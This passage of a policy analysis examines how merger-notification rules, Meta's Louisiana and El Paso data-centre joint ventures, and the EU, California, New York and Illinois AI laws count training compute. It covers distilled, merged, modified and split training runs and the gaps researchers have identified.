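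American merger law, like the ban on structuring, combines transactions according to their purpose. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before completing an acquisition above a set value. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any step taken to avoid notification and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, agreed to pay Genesis MedTech $115 million, plus later milestone payments, for a business called JC Medical. The notification threshold was then $119.5 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis in connection with the purchase. If that investment was part of the price, the total was at least $140 million, which is above the threshold. The law firm Proskauer reports that the complaint quotes an Edwards message describing the deal as "below the threshold! Intentional[.]"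 In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, though Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law. The FTC found the arrangement while investigating a different merger, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Obtains Record US$12 Million Penalty*.

Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues in *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) that wanting to avoid a filing does not by itself break the rule. In its view, companies may deliberately set a price just under the threshold, because the substance of such a deal is below it too. FTC staff have proposed a broader test, which depends on whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. The two approaches could lead to different answers for Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips.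 In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees. Neither step requires a filing, and two US senators have suggested that the companies chose this form to avoid one. The law firm thinks the rule fits this deal poorly, since Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others. It says the answer could change if a licensor dissolved after granting such a licence, because the buyer would then in effect hold the technology alone.

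## Meta's data-centre ventures: computing capacity outside the balance sheet

AI companies already put some of the computing capacity they use into entities they do not consolidate. Meta holds 20 percent of a venture that is building a data centre for it in Louisiana, and in July 2026 it announced a similar one in Texas. Meta and its executives have cited financing and flexibility as the reasons for these ventures, and have not mentioned rules on training compute. The ventures would not help Meta escape such rules, because a training run takes the same number of operations whoever owns the data centre.

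### The Louisiana venture

Meta announced the first venture in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of it. The venture will own Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish that should cost about $27 billion to develop. That figure covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta does not list servers among these costs, though it will need them to train models there.

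Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta manages the construction and the property, and it will rent the entire campus.

Debt funds part of Blue Owl's share. Beignet Investor, a company set up for the deal, issued about $27.3 billion of bonds, which it will repay gradually until May 2049, according to *The Clocks on One Building*, an essay on the venture's contracts (Perera, 2026).

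Meta's commitment as a tenant is much shorter. In its quarterly report to 31 March 2026, Meta (2026) says the leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, with options to extend them to a total of 20 years. Rent for the first four years is about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. Twenty years at the same rent would cost about $62 billion, but Meta has not committed to stay that long.

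Relying on a four-year lease to repay a debt that lasts until 2049 would be a large risk for bondholders. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if a property is worth less than an agreed threshold when the tenant leaves. The threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time.

Suppose Meta leaves when the threshold has fallen to $24 billion and the contract's other conditions are met. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

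| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta pays | Value plus Meta's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 5 | 19 | 24 |

Meta bears the loss if the campus is worth less than the threshold, but any gain above the threshold belongs to the venture, in which Meta has only a 20 percent stake.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If each extension lasts four years, Meta can leave in about 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and the guarantee covers all four dates. A lease renewed in 2045 would run until 2049, when the last bonds fall due. Bondholders can therefore expect either rent or a guarantee payment for nearly the whole life of the debt.

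Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was decisive in attracting lenders. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating at the time. According to Perera, S&P expects the guarantee to cover the remaining debt in most plausible cases where Meta does not renew the lease. The money should arrive soon after the lease ends, even if nobody has bought the campus yet. S&P also noted a weakness in the deal, since bondholders have no direct claim on the buildings as collateral.

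### Does Meta control the venture?

The venture is a variable interest entity (VIE), so Meta must consolidate it if Meta has both power over the venture's most important activities and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains.

Meta's share of the possible losses is plainly significant. Its quarterly report puts the most it could lose on the venture at $45.99 billion.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Amount ($ billion) |
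|---|---|
| Value of its 20 percent stake | 2.37 |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 |
| Highest guarantee threshold | About 28 |
| Money it still has to contribute (the remainder) | About 3.3 |
| Total | 45.99 |

The total overstates the likely cost. The rent pays for Meta's use of the campus, and Meta would owe the full threshold only if the buildings became worthless before the threshold began to fall. Meta does not consider guarantee payments probable and has recorded no liability for them.

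Meta's case for leaving the venture off its balance sheet therefore depends on who has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture. Using what it calls "significant judgment", Meta concluded that these activities are those involved in "remarketing the data center campus", which include negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta says it does not have the power to direct them and so is not the primary beneficiary.

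While Meta is the tenant, the leases determine most of the venture's income, and nobody's decisions change it much. If Meta leaves, somebody has to find new tenants or a buyer, and their decisions could change the result by billions of dollars. US accounting rules count power that a party would use only in circumstances like these.

Meta's conclusion that it lacks power over the venture depends on how it ranked the activities. If it had ranked construction or property management first, denying power would have been much harder, since Meta provides both services. Meta also decides whether to renew, and nobody has to remarket the campus while Meta stays. Its economic stake is large for a company that claims no power, which is a warning sign under the rules. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture but has guaranteed up to about $28 billion of value in a campus that costs $27 billion.

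Under the older expected-loss test, the guarantee might well have forced Meta to consolidate.

### Critics, the auditor and Washington

Jonathan Weil, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, criticised Meta's accounting treatment in November 2025. According to the summary of his column in *Beyond the hype* (deepquarry and McKenna, 2026), he found it implausible to treat the campus as a general-purpose building when Meta had designed it for its own AI work. This matters for the power test because, if few other companies could use the campus, whoever remarkets it has little to decide. A columnist at the finance magazine IFR (2026) objected that leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet fits poorly with the risk that bond investors think they have taken, since they bought the bonds largely because of Meta's promise.

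Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted the accounting but listed it as a "critical audit matter" in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Auditors use this label for important items that required especially difficult judgments. EY wrote that the hard part was deciding which activities most affect the venture and whether Meta directs them. Weil called the label a red flag. *Beyond the hype* disagrees, because nothing in the auditing standard links these labels to questionable accounting. It adds that the label does not show that the accounting is cautious either, and it takes no position on whether Meta is right.

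At an accounting conference in December 2025, SEC staff said that AI data-centre deals with several parties may raise VIE questions, and that companies need to assess power and economic interests over the life of the entity. Companies can consult the SEC's accountants confidentially, so these general remarks do not reveal the agency's view of Meta's venture.

In a January 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), some senators asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the risks of AI-related debt, citing Hyperion as an example. They wrote that the structure "conceals the company's true financial condition" and lets Meta borrow more than it otherwise could. As evidence, they noted that Meta announced up to $30 billion of its own bonds within days of publicising the venture. The timing fits their argument, but a company as profitable as Meta might have been able to sell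 those bonds anyway.

"Conceals" is too strong for the accounts Meta has published since then. The quarterly report describes the leases and the guarantee, explains why Meta does not consolidate, and gives the $45.99 billion figure. Enron's shareholders never had comparable information about Chewco. But an investor who looks only at Meta's total debt will still miss the commitment. Perera thinks Meta's accounting may be entirely sound, but stresses that it concerns control, not whether another tenant could use the campus or what the campus would be worth without Meta.

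In June 2026 two Democratic senators proposed a law on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). It would have the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, collect data from those companies. Under the text of the *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, the data would include details of the companies they have financed, including liabilities "held off-balance sheet". The data could show regulators how much lenders have at stake without settling who should consolidate a venture.

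### El Paso and the cost of flexibility

On 28 July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture with funds managed by BlackRock, the asset manager, for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The terms closely follow the Louisiana deal.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80 percent | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt raised | About $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
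| Partner's initial cash contribution | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Payment to Meta at the start | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Highest guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Planned capacity | About 2 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

As in Louisiana, Meta will manage construction and rent the whole campus for four years at first, with extensions for up to 20. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that the arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. Meta does not discuss the accounting in its announcement.

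The day after the announcement, an analyst asked Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, how investors should think about these off-balance-sheet obligations. She replied in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that the partnerships let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years, and that the value of its guarantee falls over time. She was confident that Meta would use the capacity it is building for 2026 and 2027 but much less certain about 2028 and later, when both campuses are due to open.

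Her explanation fits the leases, but Meta could want both flexibility and lower reported debt. *Bloomberg* gave the second reason in 2025, writing that the Louisiana arrangement kept the debt off Meta's books and freed up its balance sheet. CNA's *Meta, BlackRock partner on $14 billion El Paso data center venture* (2026) adds that Meta can get computing capacity without directly funding and owning the campus, at a time when investors doubt whether data centres will pay off.

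The guarantee also limits Meta's flexibility. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for computing capacity fell across the industry, but the campus would then be worth least and Meta could owe the largest payment.

Meta probably pays more for this arrangement than it would for an ordinary bond. Investors usually demand more interest on lower-rated bonds, and the Hyperion bonds are rated one notch below Meta's own. Each additional 0.1 percentage point of interest on $27.3 billion costs about $27 million a year before repayments begin. Meta would bear most of that cost through its rent, which repays the bonds. According to Perera, S&P expects the venture's income to be 1.12 times its debt payments. Part of the surplus can go to the owners, mainly the Blue Owl funds.

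Bringing all of the Hyperion bonds onto Meta's balance sheet would add 46 percent to the $58.75 billion of long-term notes it reported in March 2026. A company can reasonably pay something to avoid that, especially if it also gets a right to leave. But the comparison with an ordinary bond is incomplete without the value of that right, which depends on how likely Meta is to use it.

### What the $1.65 trillion estimate includes

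The most widely quoted total for such commitments comes from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, which found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have $1.65 trillion of debt outside their balance sheets, about eight times as much as four years earlier (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*). The five companies report $1.35 trillion on their balance sheets.

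Stanciuc describes the $1.65 trillion as money in off-balance-sheet vehicles like Enron's. Meta's own figures suggest that this description is too narrow, because such vehicles account for a fairly small part of what the company has promised to pay.

| Meta's commitments at 31 March 2026 | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Maximum exposure to the Louisiana venture | 45.99 |
| All leases that have not yet begun | 182.88 |
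| Other contracts it cannot cancel | 237.67 |

These amounts overlap because the Louisiana leases have not begun either, so adding them would count some money twice. The contracts are mostly for cloud computing, servers, network equipment and data centres. Meta signed about $24 billion more in April.

If the other four companies resemble Meta, most of the $1.65 trillion is probably future rent and purchases. A company that has agreed to rent a building from 2029 has a real obligation, but it has not yet received anything in return. Enron's lenders, by contrast, had already paid out the hundreds of millions of dollars that Enron left off its balance sheet. Calling both "hidden debt" makes the technology companies' position sound more like Enron's than it is. The analyst Gil Luria distinguishes the cases by disclosure, telling Bloomberg Law that Enron's crime was "hiding" its vehicles rather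 than having them.

Elon Musk, whose AI company is xAI, has also turned to this kind of financing, according to the title of an article cited in the Office of Rep. Foster's (2025) November request for a federal review of AI risks.

### Owner, builder, lender, operator and user

Meta manages construction and the property at the Louisiana campus and will occupy it, but owns only a fifth of the venture. The Blue Owl funds own most of it, and bondholders supplied much of the money. A regulator trying to identify who trains a model there would therefore do better to start with the lease than with the ownership records.

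The lease may not be enough either. *CNA* cites reports that Meta is in talks to rent computing power to the AI developer Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. Li confirmed that Meta had received offers for its computing capacity at several times what it paid, and said it was evaluating them. The reports do not link the talks to either campus, though Meta's announcement describes the company only as the "initial sole occupant" of El Paso.

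Suppose Meta later rented out part of that campus to another AI developer. The venture would own the buildings, investors would hold the debt, Meta would operate the site, and the other developer would train its model there. If the law required the owner to report large training runs, that duty would fall on a venture controlled by BlackRock's funds, whose managers might have no record of what the chips were doing.

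Even a data-centre owner who could measure the computation would see only what happened on its own site. Meta also buys capacity from several outside cloud companies, so a developer in Meta's position could split one training run across buildings with different owners and might be the only one who knew that the parts belonged together.

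## What AI compute rules add together and what they leave out

When a developer trains one model in several buildings with different owners, the AI laws of late 2026 leave it to the developer to add up the computation. In the European Union, the total includes the earlier training of any model whose weights (trained parameters) the developer reuses, even if another company trained it. California, New York and Illinois instead mostly count the computation one developer uses on one model. If a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, none of these laws expressly adds the large model's training to the small model's total.

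### Four laws and a revoked order

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

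A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and keep complying while the Commission decides. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers must publish basic facts about each model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

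New York passed a different law in 2025, then replaced most of its definitions with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same month, but large developers there do not have to publish a framework until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

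The 10^26 figure is older than all three state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that it matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters, but it defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which stay in force unless Congress or a court acts.

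| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What it measures | One general-purpose model | One model, and the compute one "person" used on it | Same as California | One model |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Added | Added | Added | Added |
| Reused or merged weights | Added | Merging not mentioned | Merging not mentioned | Merging not mentioned |
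| Training of a distillation parent | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned since March 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Affiliates | No separate rule | Joined for revenue only | Joined for revenue only | Joined for revenue only |

### How the Commission counts

The AI Act gives little guidance on how to count compute. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, the total includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission gave more detail in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In April 2026, the Commission's download page mentioned no revision to the guidelines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies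 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has also published answers to common questions about the thresholds.

The annex's broad principle is that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission lists several exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to count |
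|---|---|
| Every operation that directly helps to update the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any weights that the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Training the parent model in distillation |
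| | Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers |
| | Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something |
| | Repeating a calculation to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation behind all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. But if it abandons an entire data-generation experiment, it can leave out the computation, because nothing from the experiment went into the model, even if researchers learned from the failure.

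Public synthetic data is exempt because developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet and often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The Commission gives no comparable explanation for leaving out distillation parents. One possible reason is that a developer distilling another company's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. Another is that one parent can be used to train many students, and the parent's full training compute would be counted again for each of them. Neither reason is very strong when the developer trained the parent itself.

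This broad count applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and for that figure it counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

### Four models merged into one

Suppose a company trains four separate models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Every one of them is well below 10^25. The company then merges them by combining their weights into a single model, for example by averaging them. The merging itself takes very little computation, but the annex includes the training behind all the weights:

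4 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The merged model is above the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. If it had known from the start that it would merge the models, it would have had to notify the Commission as soon as it knew the total would exceed the threshold.

The sum is less obvious if the four models share an ancestor. Say the company first trained a base model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, made four copies, and trained each copy with another 1 × 10^24. Each copy has a history of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the company performed the first 3 × 10^24 only once:

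(3 × 10^24) + 4 × (1 × 10^24) = 7 × 10^24 FLOP

The annex does not mention this case. Counting the base model's training compute four times would put the merged model above the threshold, but counting it once seems the better reading because the Act measures computation used in training. Similarly, an accountant consolidating two companies cancels what they owe each other so that the same money is not reported twice.

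The result also depends on the company merging the weights. If it keeps four specialised models and sends each question to the most suitable one, it has four models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and there is no basis in the annex for adding their compute together. The Commission could still impose the stricter duties on one of them because of its capabilities, but the AI Act applies those duties to models, and a product that combines several models is a system.

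### A student of an unreleased model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The student can often learn to do much of what the parent does for far less computation.

Suppose a company trains a parent with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it unreleased, and uses it to teach a student that takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The parent has 100 billion parameters and writes 1 trillion tokens of unpublished text for the student. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the figures are:

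Generating the text: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Student's total: (6 × 10^24) + (2 × 10^23) = 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student is below the threshold. If the parent's training were counted, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

Discarded samples could bring the student closer to 10^25 FLOP. If the parent generated 10 trillion tokens and the company kept the best trillion, generating all of them would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total would be 8 × 10^24. The parent would have to generate 20 trillion tokens for the student to reach 10^25.

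Two other parts of the guidelines make this result less certain. One is the definition of "model", which the Commission interprets broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A model's life starts with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. If the company made the student by shrinking the parent and then training it further, the student could be a later stage of a model that had already passed 10^25. If the student had its own large pre-training run, it has a stronger claim to be a separate model. The Commission does not explain how this broad definition fits with the exception for distillation parents.

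The parent may also have duties of its own. The AI Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. Writing the training data for a commercial student might qualify, though the Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment. If it does qualify, the company has to assess the parent's risks even though no customer can use it, and the student's low compute total matters less.

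### The margin of error

A provider may estimate its total by any method if it documents its assumptions and believes the true total is within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24.

This does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 still has to notify the Commission. But a model with an honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, such as the student with the discarded samples, could actually be above the threshold.

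The choice of method may matter just as much. Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and formula methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, which is more than the permitted margin. A provider near the threshold could get a figure above it from one method and below it from the other. The Commission can at least ask why a provider chose the lower figure, because providers have to explain how they reached theirs.

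### When several parties work on a model

Once somebody has calculated the total, the law needs a party to hold responsible for it. Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission applies this to several kinds of collaboration:

- If one company trains a model on behalf of another, and the other places it on the market, the company that places it on the market is the provider.
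- If a developer uploads its model to a website that another company hosts, the developer is still the provider.
- If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.
- If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the customer is the provider.

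These rules make it hard to avoid the AI Act by hiring another company to train the model. The customer counts as the provider, and training done on its behalf is part of the model's lifecycle. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it places the model on the EU market. Consortium members have less certainty, because the Commission decides case by case who is responsible for the model.

### The modifier rule

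Developers often publish a model's weights, and other companies then train the model further. Many of these companies make only small changes, so giving all of them a provider's duties would be excessive. The Commission therefore treats a company that modifies another's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

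The test is relative because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same text. Under a fixed threshold, the same modification could exceed the limit for a large model but not for a small one.

The table applies the test to companies that are independent of the original developer.

| Original model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier (FLOP) | Share of the original | Combined total (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider? |
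|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 44% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Probably |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 42% | 1.7 × 10^25 | Probably, with the stricter duties |

In the first row, the combined total is above 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has to notify the Commission, because the original developer's own model is below the threshold and the modifier has not done enough to become a provider. If the original developer had added the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP itself, or paid another company to do it, it would have had to notify the Commission. A regulator therefore has to know whether the modifier was really independent. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

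In the second row, the modifier probably gets the stricter duties as well. The Commission says so explicitly only for modifications of models that already carried systemic risk. But the annex includes the compute used to train the weights a developer starts from, which brings the new provider's total to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the original developer does not reveal how much computation it used and a modifier cannot estimate the figure, the Commission applies one of two fixed thresholds instead. When the original model has systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the first two rows, this would lower the modifier's threshold from 3 × 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 90, and a modifier between the old and new thresholds would take on a provider's duties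 because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the one-third mark but expects more will as companies use more compute to modify models. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess the new version's risks, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so much further training would change them.

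### Whose computation the state laws count

The three state laws define total computation in nearly the same sentence. The total includes the original training run and any "material modifications" the developer later makes to the model, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). A single developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping below 10^26 operations and resuming work on the same model a few months later. California and New York also cover anyone who has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold, so the duties can begin long before the total reaches it.

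Work by two developers is harder to place. Suppose Company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection to A, trains the model with another 3 × 10^25:

(8 × 10^25) + (3 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The total includes the original run, so B's version appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computation to train a frontier model. A used 8 × 10^25 and B used 3 × 10^25, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish or report anything.

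B cannot be sure of that reading, because the definition of a developer refers back to the total that includes the original run, and a court might make B count A's work as its own. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. It also warns that later training can push a model over the threshold, but does not discuss cases where one company did the original training and another did the later training.

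Illinois's slightly different definition, in *Public Act 104-0538* (the enacted version of SB 315), covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It does not explicitly require the person to have used all of that computing power, which makes it somewhat easier to include B.

A draft from the Illinois General Assembly provided that an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model would be the developer of the new version if that person met the definition, and that the original developer would not be. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting the passage in May 2026, and the later text does not include it. The draft would not have settled B's position anyway, because it did not say whether A's computation counted towards meeting the definition.

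Short summaries can hide these differences. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois total as the original run and "any material modifications", without adding that the developer must be the one who applies them. The omission matters for a company that builds on somebody else's model, but not for one working on its own model.

### Affiliates and groups

All three state laws define an affiliate as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a common controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. They use the term to add up revenue, so a subsidiary that trains a frontier model cannot avoid the duties of a large developer by pointing to its own low sales if its parent earns billions.

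The laws do not add affiliates' computation the way they add revenue. If A and B were subsidiaries of one parent, the definition would combine their revenue but would not expressly combine their 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. California's law might still cover the parent, because a person who "initiated the training" can be a developer, and a parent that planned and paid for both stages has arguably used all the computation. The California Legislature did not define "person" in the new chapter, so this argument depends on general law.

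New York's definition of "person" is broader and includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that plan a run together could therefore count as one person, with a combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, even if they have different owners. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315, uses the same words. Neither text defines how much coordination counts as acting in concert. Agreeing in advance to finish another company's training run probably qualifies, but just downloading its published weights probably doesn't. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so nobody has tested this.

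The phrase appears in a general definition that also lists partnerships and committees, and New York's legislators may not have had split training runs in mind. But it provides a way to combine companies without the proof of who controls whom that the affiliate definition requires.

New York also requires large frontier developers to name their main owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent or has held that much in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only holders of at least 50 percent. These filings could help officials find companies with common owners, but only large frontier developers have to file, so two related companies that each consider themselves below the threshold would not.

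The EU annex has no rule on affiliates and often doesn't need one. If B starts from A's weights, the annex includes A's training in the model's total, whether or not A and B are affiliated. Ownership matters in the EU mainly when a regulator has to decide whether B worked on A's behalf or modified the model independently.

### The distillation rule that New York dropped

The original RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, covered distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model counted as a frontier model if its developer trained it from another frontier model by "knowledge distillation" and the computation cost more than $5 million. The law defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

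If the earlier example were ten times larger, the parent would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student 6 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, training the student would cost about $42 million, and the original law would have covered it. At the same price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would have covered some students trained with only 7 percent of the general compute threshold.

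The March 2026 amendments removed this rule. The student is now below New York's threshold, as it is in California and Illinois, whose laws do not mention distillation. Cooley describes most of the amendments as an effort to match California's law and gives no separate reason for removing this rule. A uniform definition is easier for companies that operate in several states, but the original rule covered the case that the general threshold handles worst, where a model has inherited abilities from training that its own compute total does not include.

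The EU annex specifies how to count the compute in a merged model, but the state laws are less clear. Four models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each would total 1.6 × 10^26, but the state laws refer to "the original training run" in the singular and do not mention merging. A regulator could treat the merger as a material modification of one of the four models, then argue for adding the compute of the other three, because the laws list what the total "shall include" without ruling out additions.

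### Gaps that researchers have identified

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) discuss four techniques that can preserve or improve a model's capabilities while using less training computation. They argue that these techniques could become loopholes in the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, and recommend policy changes to address them. Their argument does not depend on any developer having used the techniques to avoid a threshold.

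| Technique | In the EU count | In the state counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Included for the same provider; the one-third test applies to others | Included for the same developer |
| Reusing existing models | Included if the developer reuses the weights | Included for one developer's own earlier model; otherwise unclear |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | Included, because the small model's weights are the starting point | Probably included as a material modification |
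| Using more computation when the model answers questions | Left out, except to generate unpublished training data | Left out |

The Commission's guidelines, published after the paper, address much of the problem with reused weights. They do less about distillation, where the student model receives the parent's outputs instead of its weights. Computation used to generate answers is a different kind of gap, because it usually happens after the developer has finished counting. Adding it to the training total would be awkward, since two customers can run the same model with very different amounts of computation. The Commission's power to act on a model's capabilities is more useful for this gap than a longer list of operations to count.

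### Splitting work among cloud companies

A developer that rents chips from three cloud companies has to add together the compute it uses from all three under each of these laws, so splitting the work among them does not reduce the legal total. But it makes the total harder for anyone else to check, because each cloud company sees only its own share, just as each bank that sold Waldemar Ratzlaf a check saw only that check.

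Egan and Heim (2023) raised this problem in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require cloud companies to keep records, verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computation, and report high-risk cases, modeled on banks' duty to know their customers. Splitting computation across several providers could weaken such a scheme, because each provider might see too little to report.

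Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training methods which need less communication between sites could increase the risk of compute structuring and make large runs harder to detect. They also say that some policy tools, such as export controls on chips, remain relevant. In modelling published in 2026, distributed training is possible but costs more than training in one place.

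The extra cost of splitting a run gives developers a reason not to do it solely to avoid a threshold, particularly when the duties are mainly to publish documents and report incidents. But developers may also split training across several sites because no single site has enough power or chips, and a rule that treated every divided run as suspicious would affect them too. The existing laws avoid this problem by adding up the operations regardless of location, but they depend on the developer to report the total truthfully.

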